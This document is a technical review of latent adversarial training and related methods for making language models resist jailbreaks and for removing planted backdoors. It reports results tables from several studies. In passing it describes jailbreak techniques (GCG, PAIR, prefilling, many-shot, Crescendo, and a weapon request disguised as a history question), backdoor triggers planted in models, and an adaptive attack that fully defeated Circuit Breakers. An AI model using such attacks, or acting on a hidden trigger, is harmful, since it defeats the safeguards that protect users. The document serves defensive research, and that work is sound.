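Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers instead of choosing one. Against jailbreaks they used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, and the search adjusted all four perturbations together. Each layer has its own budget ε and the residual stream carries additions forward, so the perturbations could add up to a shift of 4ε by layer 30, ignoring the effect of the layers in between. A given ε is therefore a weaker limit than in single-layer LAT. Layer 30 is also close to the output, where Jermyn had warned that an adversary can simply write the forbidden word. The budget there has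 to be small enough to leave the model a chance of refusing.

The perturbations were applied only to the prompt's tokens because the adversary trains on a harmful answer and the model trains on a refusal. These replies differ in wording and length, so a perturbation fitted to the fifth token of one has no corresponding token in the other. The prompt is the same in both cases, and attention carries the effect of its perturbed activations into the reply.

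*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* reports that its learned defensive edit worked best when applied to a window of tokens at the end of the input and not in very late layers.

A model trained only to refuse under attack could succeed by refusing everything. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore added a second loss on harmless conversations from a dataset called UltraChat, with no perturbation present. For Llama-2 this was ordinary fine-tuning on the replies in the dataset. For Llama-3 they penalised the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's predictions and the new model's, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

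$$\mathcal L_{\text{benign}}=\mathrm{KL}\big[P_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights. The KL penalty generally worked better. They suggest that this is because a capable model may already write better replies than the dataset contains, in which case imitating the dataset makes it worse.

Even with this second loss, LAT is hard to set up. Sheshadri and colleagues found that results depended on the dataset, the layers and the budget, and they searched over budgets in every experiment. Keeping training stable also required code to handle numerical errors.

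### Noise, input attacks and latent attacks compared

Casper and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of random and optimised perturbations. In each of three tasks, they first fine-tuned a model on poisoned data to implant eight backdoors. They then fine-tuned it on clean data in one of three ways:

- with random latent perturbations;
- with adversarial perturbations of the input, or of the embeddings for text models;
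- with untargeted LAT.

They ran each method with several budgets and tested many checkpoints from each run. They then plotted performance on clean data against robustness and looked at the Pareto frontier, the set of checkpoints that no other checkpoint beats on both measures.

#### Images

The image model was ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained to classify photographs from ImageNet. It had eight backdoors. Four were triggered by a patch of 64 by 64 pixels inserted into the image, and the other four by features that occur naturally in some images. Each trigger made the model give a particular wrong label, which the researchers had picked at random. They then fine-tuned the model for one epoch on clean images and tested it on clean images, on images with the triggers, and under 18 kinds of attack not used in training.

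LAT checkpoints made up all three Pareto frontiers, and no checkpoint trained with random noise reached any of them. The area under LAT's frontier was 68% larger than that for adversarial training on the input in two of the three comparisons, and 1.5% larger in the third. These percentages depend on where one starts measuring the area, so they do not translate into accuracy, but two of the gains are clearly large.

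Most of the checkpoints trained on input attacks were less robust to the 18 unfamiliar attacks than the model was before this training. Earlier work with the same set of attacks had found that this kind of training could help, and it did help in some of Casper and colleagues' runs. Still, the result shows that training against one kind of perturbation can make a model less robust to others.

The layer they chose helps explain why noise did so badly. They perturbed the output of the last residual block, which for a standard ImageNet input is a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each point, or 100,352 coordinates. After that, the network only averages over the grid and applies one linear layer. Both steps are linear, so we can compare the perturbations exactly. Before any clipping, the best perturbation with a given L2 norm changes the gap between two classes' scores by about 317 times (the square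 root of 100,352) as much as a typical random vector of the same norm.

LAT in this experiment is simpler than the talk of hidden concepts suggests. Training under the worst perturbation at this layer amounts to requiring the correct class to outscore the others by a comfortable margin, so the earlier layers have to produce features that keep the classes well apart. Random noise of the same length requires a margin several hundred times smaller, which most correctly classified images would already have.

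#### Classifying text

For text classification, Casper and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-large to recognise descriptions of people being injured. Each backdoor was a single sentence with the wrong label, repeated 250 times in the training data. For example, they labelled a sentence about a robot violently attacking someone as containing no injury. These backdoors are closer to memorised errors than to triggers that would work in any text. To test robustness, they used examples that people had written to fool such classifiers.

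The differences were much smaller than on images. LAT increased the area under the frontier by about 1% over embedding-space training. It generally performed best in the middle of each frontier, where the trade-off between clean and robust performance is most balanced, but not along the whole frontier, and it did not always beat noise.

A small gap is not surprising here, because the competing method perturbed the embeddings, which are the network's first latent activations. The comparison was therefore between the same kind of attack at the embeddings and at layer 3.

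#### Generating text

In the third task, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable replies. For each backdoor, they poisoned 25 of the desirable examples with a keyword from the radio alphabet, such as "alpha" or "bravo", followed by a particular nonsense sentence. They then trained on 10,000 desirable replies under each kind of perturbation and measured the model's loss on desirable text, undesirable text and the nonsense sentences. They ran the experiment separately on Anthropic-HH, which contains preferred and rejected replies, and BeaverTails, which contains harmless and harmful ones.

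| | Anthropic-HH | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting undesirable text | No clear difference | LAT better than embedding attacks |
| Removing backdoors | LAT better than embedding attacks | Embedding attacks better than LAT |

On Anthropic-HH, the loss on undesirable text rose and fell with the loss on desirable text for every method, probably because the preferred and rejected replies are so similar. The backdoor results are harder to explain, because the eight backdoors were identical in both experiments but the better method changed with the dataset.

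All three methods sometimes strengthened a backdoor. With some settings and stopping times, the model was more likely to produce the nonsense sentence after the clean training than before it. All three methods use perturbations, so without a comparison to ordinary fine-tuning, we can't tell how much of this effect comes from the perturbations and how much from the additional training.

This also limits how useful a Pareto frontier is to a developer. The frontier shows the best trade-offs among many checkpoints, and finding them requires measuring robustness to the backdoors. A developer who doesn't know the triggers can't do that, and might stop training at a checkpoint where a backdoor has become stronger.

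#### How fair the comparison was to noise

Casper and colleagues gave the random perturbations the same norms as the optimised ones, but chose which layer to perturb based on how well latent adversarial training (LAT) performed there. Random perturbations might have performed better at another layer.

They also repeated the experiments with each neuron's perturbation scaled by how much that neuron's value varies within a batch, for both noise and adversarial methods, and found no clear difference. This scaling partly provides the fairer control that Lee and Heimersheim's results suggest is needed. It accounts for the spread of each neuron's values but not for correlations between neurons, so most of the noise still points in directions along which activations vary little.

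Overall, the experiments support using optimised perturbations rather than noise of the same norm, strongly for images and weakly for text. They do not show how noise with a larger norm or a better-chosen direction would compare. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks or models with more than 7 billion parameters.

### Jailbreaks under targeted attacks

Sheshadri and colleagues tested jailbreaks directly, with a targeted adversary. This required triples of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal, which they generated with existing models. Mistral-7B generated the requests, starting from examples in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. Zephyr-7B-Beta, a model trained to be helpful, generated the harmful answers, and Llama-2-7B-chat generated the refusals. To keep the requests varied, the researchers grouped them by similarity and took one from each group.

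Their full method combines refusal training with targeted attacks on the embeddings and the four later layers. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B and includes a version of the method that differs only in using an untargeted adversary. All numbers are percentages. Every column except MMLU gives attack success rates, averaged over three training runs for the trained models. AutoPrompt is another gradient-based search for adversarial tokens. The many-shot attack, which the researchers combined with GCG, fills the prompt with examples of a model complying.

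| Training | MMLU | Direct request | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| Refusal training | 63.9 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| With untargeted attacks | 63.6 | 0.0 | 9.9 | 37.5 | 0.7 | 7.6 | 0.0 |
| With targeted attacks | 61.3 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Adding targeted attacks to refusal training cut PAIR's success rate from 14.3% to 3.3% and GCG's from 3.9% to 0.9%, but lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.6 points. The model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written to resemble the harmful ones in style.

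The untargeted version kept almost all the model's general knowledge. It resisted direct requests, AutoPrompt and many-shot attacks as well as the targeted version, or nearly as well. PAIR succeeded three times as often against it as against the targeted version, and GCG more than eight times as often. The largest absolute difference was on prefilling, which succeeded 37.5% of the time against the untargeted version and 6.8% against the targeted one.

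The untargeted version also performed worse than refusal training without perturbations on prefilling and GCG. Optimising a perturbation therefore does not guarantee an improvement, and the adversary's objective can matter more than whether training includes an adversary.

The loss functions may explain the prefilling result, though nobody appears to have tested this. The term that discourages the harmful reply is $-\log(1-p)$, and its gradient is close to zero unless $p$ is sizeable. A targeted adversary raises $p$, so training pushes the model strongly away from the harmful answer, including from its later words given its earlier ones. An untargeted adversary only makes the refusal less likely, so the harmful answer may remain improbable throughout training. The model then gets little training in abandoning a harmful answer that has already begun, which it must do to resist a prefilling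 attack.

#### What the latent attacks add

The Llama-3 results cannot show whether the improvement comes from perturbing the later layers or the embeddings, since the method perturbs both. For Llama-2-7B-chat, Sheshadri and colleagues also trained a version with embedding attacks only. They scored these results with a different automatic judge, from the HarmBench benchmark, which counts more replies as harmful. MT-Bench scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

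| Training | MMLU | MT-Bench | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 0.633 | 39.0 | 59.4 | 22.9 | 41.7 | 94.9 |
| Refusal training | 45.6 | 0.632 | 31.7 | 22.6 | 28.5 | 49.0 | 45.8 |
| R2D2 | 44.1 | 0.569 | 18.0 | 21.5 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 11.1 |
| Embedding attacks | 44.8 | 0.622 | 17.7 | 14.6 | 2.1 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Embedding and latent attacks | 45.4 | 0.586 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

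Adding latent attacks reduced PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 5.0% and GCG's from 8.0% to 1.8%. Both differences are large compared with the variation between training runs. The difference for prefilling attacks is not large by that measure, and AutoPrompt and many-shot attacks show no difference. Conversation quality, measured on MT-Bench, fell from 0.622 to 0.586.

R2D2 did slightly better against AutoPrompt and about as well against GCG, the attack it uses in training. It did much worse against PAIR, which produces readable prompts, even though it requires far more compute. The latent perturbations protected against both attacks without resembling either.

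#### How much the judge matters

The absolute rates are less reliable than the comparisons. On the original Llama-3-8B, PAIR succeeded 8.9% of the time as judged by StrongReject and 54.0% as judged by HarmBench. After LAT, the rates were 3.3% and 9.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues read some of the replies and estimate that, in some cases, most of the attacks StrongReject counted as successful may have been false positives.

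The methods rank in the same order under both judges, but the size of the improvement also varies with the test. When Yu and colleagues tested the released LAT model, PAIR's success rate fell from 29.9% to 20.7%, a much smaller reduction than under either judge here.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to jailbreak their Llama-3 models by hand. They describe the models as relatively difficult to jailbreak, but they sometimes succeeded, for instance by presenting a request about an improvised weapon as a question about twentieth-century history.

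### Stronger attacks

An adaptive evaluation tailors the attack to the defence being tested. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) argues that any credible safety claim now needs one, because non-adaptive tests consistently overestimate robustness. It cites two attacks on latent-space defences as warnings. Schwinn and Geisler tested Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own activations when it begins to produce harmful text. They made only three changes to an embedding-space attack from the original evaluation and succeeded 100% of the time against both released models. Bailey and colleagues defeated defences that look for suspicious activations, using attacks optimised to produce harmful text while keeping the activations harmless in appearance.

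Neither result is about LAT, and Bailey and colleagues' method exploits a detector, which a LAT-trained model doesn't have. But the Circuit Breakers result is a reason for caution, because Circuit Breakers had also looked strong under its original tests. Sheshadri and colleagues used some attacks that search for prompts that work against the model being tested, such as GCG and PAIR, but none that they designed specifically to defeat LAT.

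In later tests, LAT-trained models have resisted some attacks better than others. They have mostly held up well against GCG, but other prompts have been more successful. Xie and colleagues, for example, found that CodeAttack prompts still worked about half the time on Llama-3-8B. Attackers who can steer the activations directly have usually succeeded. *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* (2025) re-optimised a latent attack against five models trained with LAT to resist it. The attack succeeded less often than before, but the paper did not test whether the training also protected against other attacks.

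Multi-turn attacks are another gap. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) applied R2D2 to three vulnerable small models and reduced the average attack success rate from 58% to 10%. The success rate of attacks similar to those in training fell to nearly zero, but PAIR still succeeded 21% of the time, and PAP, which uses persuasive arguments, 19%. Crescendo, which escalates gradually from an innocent conversation, worked almost as well as before. R2D2 searches for adversarial text, so a method that perturbs activations might not share this weakness. Sheshadri and colleagues used no multi-turn attacks in their experiments, so their results do not show whether it does.

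## Restricting where an optimised perturbation may go

In LAT, the search can move an activation in any direction, as long as the perturbation is no longer than ε. A perturbation along the refusal direction can move it only along a single line. Researchers have tried several restrictions between these two extremes, such as reshaping the ε-ball to fit the activations and searching only for changes that preserve a prompt's meaning.

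### Fitting the ball to the activations

An L2 ball allows perturbations of the same size in every direction. Casper and colleagues point out that this is reasonable for images, because all pixels have similar distributions, but that neurons inside a network may have different ones. A change of 2 is small for a neuron whose value typically varies by 10, but enormous for one that varies by 0.1.

The simplest correction is to multiply each coordinate of δ by the corresponding neuron's standard deviation, but this made no clear difference in Casper and colleagues' experiments.

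Whitening goes further and also accounts for correlations between neurons. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the activations, and write it as $C=U\Lambda U^{\top}$. The columns of $U$ are the principal directions, and the diagonal of $\Lambda$ holds the variances $\lambda_i$ along them. The adversary searches for a vector $u$ in an ordinary ball, and the training code converts it into a perturbation of the activations:

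$$\delta=U\Lambda^{1/2}u,\qquad \|u\|_2\le\epsilon .$$

The resulting perturbations fill an ellipsoid, $\delta^{\top}C^{-1}\delta\le\epsilon^2$, which extends $\epsilon\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ along each principal direction.

If two neurons each have variance 50.5 and their covariance is 49.5, their joint activations form a long, thin cloud along the diagonal, with a standard deviation of 10 along it and 1 across it. With ε = 0.5, the whitened ball becomes an ellipse that extends 5 along the cloud and 0.5 across it, half a standard deviation in each direction.

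Rescaling each neuron does not help here, because both neurons have a standard deviation of about 7.1 and the ball stays a circle, now with radius 3.6. It extends 3.6 standard deviations across the cloud but only about a third of a standard deviation along it. Casper and colleagues' null result is therefore weak evidence about whitening.

Whitening also changes which perturbation the search finds. Suppose the gradient $g$ of the adversary's objective has a component of 1 along the cloud and 3 across it. A plain search follows the gradient and moves mostly across the cloud. The best whitened perturbation is proportional to $Cg$ and moves 4.8 along the cloud and only 0.14 across it. To first order, it raises the objective by 5.2, compared with 15.1 for a plain perturbation of the same length. However, the plain perturbation ends up about 4.5 standard deviations across the cloud, where activations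 almost never occur.

Sheshadri and colleagues tried whitening on one task, making Llama-2-7B-chat forget the Harry Potter books. They computed the principal directions from activations on Harry Potter text and on a version with the distinctive details replaced by generic ones. They hoped this would steer the attacks toward coherent features of the text. GPT-4 then scored how much Harry Potter content appeared in the model's completions.

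The whitened attacks helped much less than the plain ones. When the prompt included a summary of the books, adding plain LAT to unlearning cut the score from 11.6% to 3.9%, while adding whitened LAT cut it only from 13.0% to 11.9%.

The two LAT models finished with almost the same MMLU score, 44.0% and 43.9%. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the whitened version as having a better trade-off with general ability because its score rose by 0.8 points from its own baseline, while the other model's fell by 1.7. The baselines differed, probably because the whitened runs also used low-rank adapters, which train small added matrices and leave the original weights unchanged. This experiment gives no reason to prefer whitening. The whitened version's unlearning was also weaker, but the experiment cannot show how much of that came from whitening and how much from the adapters.

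### On and off the data manifold

Whitening treats the activations as an ellipsoidal cloud. They may instead lie near a curved surface, called the data manifold. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on it. A spiral wire in a room has an intrinsic dimension of 1, even though it extends in all three directions. (An earlier section used the term for the number of directions a search needs. Here it describes the data.)

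An on-manifold perturbation moves an activation to another point that ordinary data could produce, while an off-manifold perturbation moves it to a point that ordinary data could not produce. Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, argue that training on off-manifold perturbations makes a model more robust, while training on on-manifold ones helps it generalise to ordinary test data. They add that a layer with a low intrinsic dimension tends to produce more off-manifold perturbations, because ordinary data occupies less of the surrounding space.

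An earlier version of this work, *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024), describes the measurements. To estimate intrinsic dimension, they took the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If $\mu$ is the second distance divided by the first and $I$ is the intrinsic dimension, then $\mu$ has the density

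$$f(\mu)=I\,\mu^{-(I+1)},\qquad \mu\ge 1 .$$

The median ratio is $2^{1/I}$, which is 2 for points on a line and about 1.07 for points on a ten-dimensional surface. They divided the estimate by the number of coordinates in the layer to compare layers of different widths. They estimated how far an adversarial example lay off the manifold by projecting it onto the leading principal directions and measuring the residual. This treats the manifold as flat, so it could count some movement along a curved manifold as movement off it.

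They found opposite trends in two families of language model. BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which read a whole text at once and are mostly used for classification and search. Their intrinsic dimension relative to width fell with depth, and adversarial examples lay further off the manifold in later layers. In Llama-2-7B, Vicuna and Mistral-7B, which are decoders and write text one token at a time, relative intrinsic dimension rose with depth, as it did in three vision models, so it was lowest in the first layer.

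Adversarial training usually perturbs the input or the embeddings. In vision models, this greatly improves robustness but lowers ordinary accuracy. In encoders, it improves robustness less, and accuracy stays the same or rises slightly. Altinisik and colleagues argue that the results differ because early perturbations are mostly off-manifold in vision models and mostly on-manifold in encoders.

Intrinsic dimension cannot fully explain a large difference between layers. If a manifold has 20 dimensions in a space of 768, the width of the standard BERT model, about 97% of a random perturbation's squared length points off the manifold. Halving the intrinsic dimension raises this only to 99%. Any large difference must come from the direction of the gradient, which intrinsic dimension alone does not determine.

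### Choosing a layer by its intrinsic dimension

Altinisik and colleagues turned the idea into a training method called SMAAT:

1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension of each layer.
2. Choose the layer with the lowest value, or the deepest such layer if several tie.
3. Search for adversarial perturbations at that layer, freeze everything before it, and train the rest of the network.

For BERT and RoBERTa, the perturbed layer was always the last one, so the search perturbed only the vector that goes into the final classifier. The table shows average accuracy under three attacks that replace words, for example with synonyms. The embedding-space method is FreeLB++, which perturbs the first layer.

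| Model and task | Standard training | Embedding-space | SMAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news topics | 34.2 | 47.1 | 73.5 |
| BERT, film reviews | 8.7 | 32.6 | 67.4 |
| BERT, Yelp reviews | 8.0 | 10.6 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa, news topics | 30.5 | 55.8 | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 3.8 | 18.1 | 72.9 |
| RoBERTa, Yelp reviews | 15.7 | 39.9 | 82.6 |

These gains are very large, and accuracy on unaltered text never fell more than half a point below that of standard training. The embedding-space method had the highest accuracy on unaltered text in four of the six cases, as the manifold argument would suggest, but it never beat standard training by more than a point.

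SMAAT also made a document retrieval model more robust. When an attacker planted 50 adversarial passages, SMAAT raised the share of queries with none of them in the top ten results from 26.1% to 85.7%.

Results were more uneven for safety filters, small classifiers that flag harmful prompts before they reach a chat model. On AdvBench prompts with GCG suffixes, a BERT filter's detection rate rose from 0% to 100%. On a second dataset, a RoBERTa filter's rate rose from 0.3% to 96.8%, but a BERT filter's rose only from 26.4% to 51.6%, barely better than the 48.5% it reached with embedding-space training.

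These numbers may overstate SMAAT's robustness. SMAAT freezes the encoder, so replacing a word shifts the vector that reaches the classifier exactly as much as it did before, and the improvement must come from the classifier. Training may have moved the classifier's decision boundary further from the data, which would be real robustness. It may also have made the classifier so confident that its probabilities hardly change when a word does, which would give little guidance to attacks that rely on those changes. An attack that used the raw scores would help distinguish these explanations.

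SMAAT needs less computation than standard adversarial training because its search runs through only the last layers of the network. The 2024 version reports that SMAAT needs 25–33% of the GPU time of standard adversarial training, whereas the abstract of the 2025 version reports a 25–33% cut. The first figure fits better with the 2024 version's statement that SMAAT is on average three times as fast. For decoders, which include most chat models, the rule picks the first layer, so the search runs through the whole network and SMAAT saves no computation.

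It is less clear that intrinsic dimension is what matters. When Altinisik and colleagues perturbed different layers of BERT on the Yelp task, robustness rose with depth while accuracy stayed similar. But intrinsic dimension fell with depth, so either could explain the gain in robustness. The slides from their conference talk report that low intrinsic dimension also goes with robustness in Llama-2 and VGG, an image model. Intrinsic dimension rises with depth in those models, so this is better evidence that depth alone is not responsible.

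Experiments with LAT fit the rule poorly. DeBERTa is an encoder, so the rule should point to a late layer, but Casper and colleagues got their best results at layer 3 of 24. In their image experiments with ResNet-50, perturbing a late layer worked better than perturbing the input, although the rule points to early layers in vision models. Sheshadri and colleagues improved Llama-2's robustness to some jailbreaks by adding attacks on four later layers to attacks on the embeddings. None of these experiments measured intrinsic dimension, and DeBERTa and ResNet-50 may not follow the trends found in other models. Still, a developer using LAT would do better to test several layers than to rely on the rule.

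The manifold argument offers one explanation for the whitening result. Whitened attacks favour directions in which activations normally vary, so they should stay closer to the manifold, and training against them should protect less. Sheshadri and colleagues did find weaker unlearning with whitened attacks, but because of the adapters this evidence is only suggestive.

### Preserving the meaning of the prompt

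If the expected threat is ordinary rewording, the developer can try to limit the search to perturbations that act like paraphrases. Fu and Barez (2025) developed Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP) for this purpose in *Same Question, Different Words*.

They started from RobustAlpaca, a set of 100 user queries with ten paraphrases each. For every query, they compared Llama-2-13b-chat's activations on the original with those on the paraphrase that produced the worst answer. The distance between the two was larger on average than that between pairs of paraphrases, and it correlated only moderately with the drop in answer quality (a rank correlation of 0.36). The comparison of averages is not quite fair, because the original query may differ systematically from all its paraphrases. It would have been better to compare the worst paraphrase's distance from the original with the other paraphrases'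 distances from it.

LAP therefore looks for the longest perturbation that barely changes the loss on the desired reply. Let $J_0$ be the loss without a perturbation and $J_\delta$ the loss with it. The search solves

$$\max_\delta\ \|\delta\|_2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad |J_\delta-J_0|\le\tau ,$$

where τ is a small tolerance. A penalty enforces the limit, and its weight rises when the loss changes too much and falls when it does not. The developer then trains the model on the desired reply with the perturbation in place, and mixes in ordinary fine-tuning.

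This reverses the usual roles in LAT, which limits the perturbation's length and searches for the highest loss. Fu and Barez reason that a paraphrase should not make the right reply much less likely. But the limit on the loss does not check meaning directly, and it excludes the paraphrases that the method is meant to guard against, those that preserve the meaning but still ruin the answer.

The table gives the percentage of answers that a judge model preferred to GPT-4's answer. The worst-case score uses the least successful wording of each query.

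| Training | Llama-3-8B, worst | Llama-3-8B, average | Mistral-7B, worst | Mistral-7B, average | Llama-2-13B, worst | Llama-2-13B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 1.44 | 15.39 | 0.01 | 12.62 | 0.04 | 13.24 |
| Added paraphrases | 1.77 | 13.75 | 1.64 | 12.38 | 2.50 | 13.34 |
| LAT | 2.04 | 14.98 | 1.38 | 12.06 | 2.50 | 13.81 |
| LAP | 1.99 | 15.48 | 1.59 | 14.05 | 4.01 | 14.08 |

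LAP raised the worst-case score by about 0.5 to 4 points over fine-tuning alone. Its score differed from LAT's by −0.05, 0.21 and 1.51 points, and this is the comparison relevant to restriction. One query counts for 1 point in the first two tests and 2.5 points in the third, which used 40 queries. Each difference is therefore smaller than one query, too small to show that LAP protects better than LAT against the worst wording.

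The scores also vary between experiments. In a separate test of LAP's components on Llama-3-8B, the full method had a worst-case score of 4.98, compared with 1.99 in the main comparison. Fu and Barez do not explain the discrepancy, which is larger than any difference between LAP and LAT.

In that separate test, a version without the limit on the loss scored 1.56. With no limit, the search lengthens whatever vector it starts from. If that vector is random, this version amounts to training on random noise, and the result would be some evidence that the limit is useful. But the gap of 3.4 points is not much larger than the unexplained difference between LAP's two scores.

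The perturbations also probably did not resemble paraphrases. In Llama-3-8B, they grew steadily over eight search steps but stayed shorter than about 0.4, and changing τ had little effect on their length. In Llama-2-13b-chat, the distances between real wordings were mostly between 10 and 35. Activations can differ in scale between models, but this gap is large enough to suggest that the perturbations were much smaller than the change caused by a typical rewording.

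LAP had fewer side effects than LAT on one set of easy science questions, where Llama-3-8B scored 81.0% after LAP and 62.8% after LAT, compared with 80.3% after fine-tuning alone. Most other scores were similar. LAP also seemed to combine well with later preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers. With that training, the average score was 31.5% after LAP and 24.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, although the worst-case score was nearly the same (5.1% and 4.8%).

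### Are adversarial perturbations already low-rank?

If optimised perturbations for different prompts all lay in the same small subspace, a developer could find that subspace once and search only there. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* that adversarial perturbations have a low-rank structure, but their evidence comes from perturbing image pixels, not language-model activations.

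Their theoretical argument starts from the chain rule. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of a classifier's output scores with respect to its input, with one row for each class. The gradient of the loss is $J^{\top}v$ for some vector $v$, so it is a combination of the rows of $J$. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. At any one image, the gradient therefore lies in a subspace with less than 1% of the input's dimensions.

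The argument does not carry over to a language model's activations. Llama-3-8B has about 128,000 possible next tokens but only 4,096 coordinates per token in its residual stream, so the limit is larger than the space's dimension. Even for images, $J$ changes from one input to the next, so the argument limits the search at each point without showing that different images share a subspace.

Liu and colleagues treated each colour channel as a matrix and looked at how an attack changed its singular values. About 70% of the relative changes were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80% on a dataset of birds. When they rebuilt perturbations from only the top 20% of singular values, the median length rose only slightly, from 2.27 to 2.44. This shows that individual perturbations have a simple spatial pattern, which is again different from showing that many images share a subspace.

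The best evidence for a shared subspace comes from attacks on models whose gradients the attacker can't see. Liu and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs it, on gradients from a different model and different images. They then restricted existing attacks to perturbations the autoencoder could produce. For one attack on ImageNet, the median perturbation length needed to succeed fell from 10.55 to about 4.

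This is a big improvement, but it might not help a developer using LAT. An attacker without gradients has to estimate a good direction from many queries, which is easier when there are fewer directions. A developer, by contrast, gets the exact gradient from one backward pass. Liu and colleagues suggest that low-rank perturbations could save memory in adversarial training, but they leave this to future work. The saving would be small for a language model, since a perturbation of a 100-token prompt at one layer has about 410,000 numbers, while the model has billions of weights.

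### Restriction at equal attack strength

If a restricted and an unrestricted search have the same L2 budget and each finds the most damaging perturbation available, the restricted search cannot do more damage, because every perturbation within its limits is also available to the unrestricted search. Restriction could still improve robustness if the resulting perturbations are more like the real threat, or if they harm ordinary abilities less and so let the developer use a larger budget.

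*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2025) gives some theoretical support for defending certain directions more than others. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues analysed linear classifiers and found directions that training can defend without any loss of accuracy. But they also identified uniform protection as an effective defence, and linear classifiers are very different from chat models.

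None of the experiments above shows that restriction improves robustness at equal attack strength. SMAAT has the largest gains, but it changes the layer and the number of weights being trained, and does not restrict the perturbation's direction within the chosen layer. LAP changes the adversary's goal as well as its limits, and Liu and colleagues did not train a model on low-rank perturbations.

A fair test would compare a plain ball with a restricted set using the same model, layer and trainable weights. The developer would adjust the two budgets until both attacks raised the loss equally before training, then compare the trained models on text attacks that neither search had imitated. The comparison would also be worth repeating with budgets that reduce general ability equally, because developers are usually limited by how much general ability the model can lose.

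## Removing backdoors without knowing the trigger

A developer who downloads a model may suspect a backdoor and guess what it does, for instance that it makes the model answer harmful requests. They can collect such requests and pair them with refusals. But without the trigger, these examples only cover cases where the model already refuses.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a backdoor depends on one unit inside the model with output $w\max(0,\,t^{\top}h-b)$, where $h$ is the activation, $t$ is the direction in which the trigger moves it, and $b$ is a threshold. On an ordinary prompt, $t^{\top}h$ stays below $b$, so the unit's output and the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ are both zero, and fine-tuning does not change $w$. A perturbation that lifts $t^{\top}h$ above $b$ turns the unit on, and training can then shrink $w$. Real backdoors share weights with the rest of the model,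 so ordinary fine-tuning sometimes weakens them by accident.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, found that fine-tuning is an unreliable way to remove backdoors. They planted six backdoors, one at a time, in each of two models with 4 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions cut the average attack success rate from about 99% to 69% in Gemma and 65% in Qwen. Fine-tuning on the same instructions with the actual trigger inserted cut the rate to 1% or less for backdoors that insult the user or refuse the request, but the rate stayed between 84% and 92% for backdoors that insert a secret key into code. Those backdoors respond to coding requests that contain the trigger, and the training instructions were general, so training probably seldom activated them even with the trigger inserted.

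Adversarial training, which searches for bad prompts and trains the model on them, can also backfire. It sometimes strengthened a backdoor that Hubinger's group had planted, which was triggered by the year 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that this training could make the model better at distinguishing the real trigger from similar inputs. Supervised safety training and reinforcement learning did not reliably remove the backdoor either.

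### Why one vector might stand in for a trigger

Many triggers work on almost any prompt. We can write the change that such a trigger causes in the activations on prompt $i$ as $d_i=m+r_i$, where $m$ is the average change across prompts and $r_i$ is the part specific to that prompt. If $m$ accounts for most of the trigger's effect, a developer can look for one vector that works on every prompt and ignore the trigger's wording.

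In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) plotted activations from the ninth of 32 layers in six backdoored models along the top two principal components. Each trigger moved different prompts in roughly the same direction. A two-dimensional plot can hide a lot of variation, but later measurements support the finding.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) trained models with pairs of backdoors that both unlocked harmful answers. They computed the average $m$ for each trigger from 50 examples. In the middle and later layers, the cosine between the two averages was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two inserted strings, and 0.6 to 0.8 for some triggers of different types, such as an inserted word and a Shakespearean style. They caution that some of this similarity may come from the similar outputs of the two backdoors.

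Two averages can agree even when individual prompts vary widely, so we also need to know whether removing $m$ disables the backdoor. Kim and colleagues tested this with known triggers. They edited the weights in the middle and later layers so that each layer could no longer write along its own backdoor direction, and made a further correction to preserve refusal. The average attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen, so these backdoors depended mostly on one direction per layer.

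### How BEEAR works

Zeng and colleagues assume that the developer has the model's weights but doesn't know the trigger, how the attacker planted it, or whether there is a backdoor at all. The developer supplies harmful requests, the refusals they should get, an example of unwanted behaviour, and some ordinary conversations. For most of the models, the unwanted behaviour was just the word "Sure" at the start of a reply. One round of training goes as follows:

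1. Start with a perturbation δ of zero at layer 9, covering the last five tokens of the input.
2. Sample 150 harmful requests, add the same δ to the activations for all of them, and follow the gradient to make "Sure" more likely and the refusals less likely.
3. Hold δ fixed and train the weights to produce the refusals despite it. At the same time, train on ordinary conversations with no perturbation.
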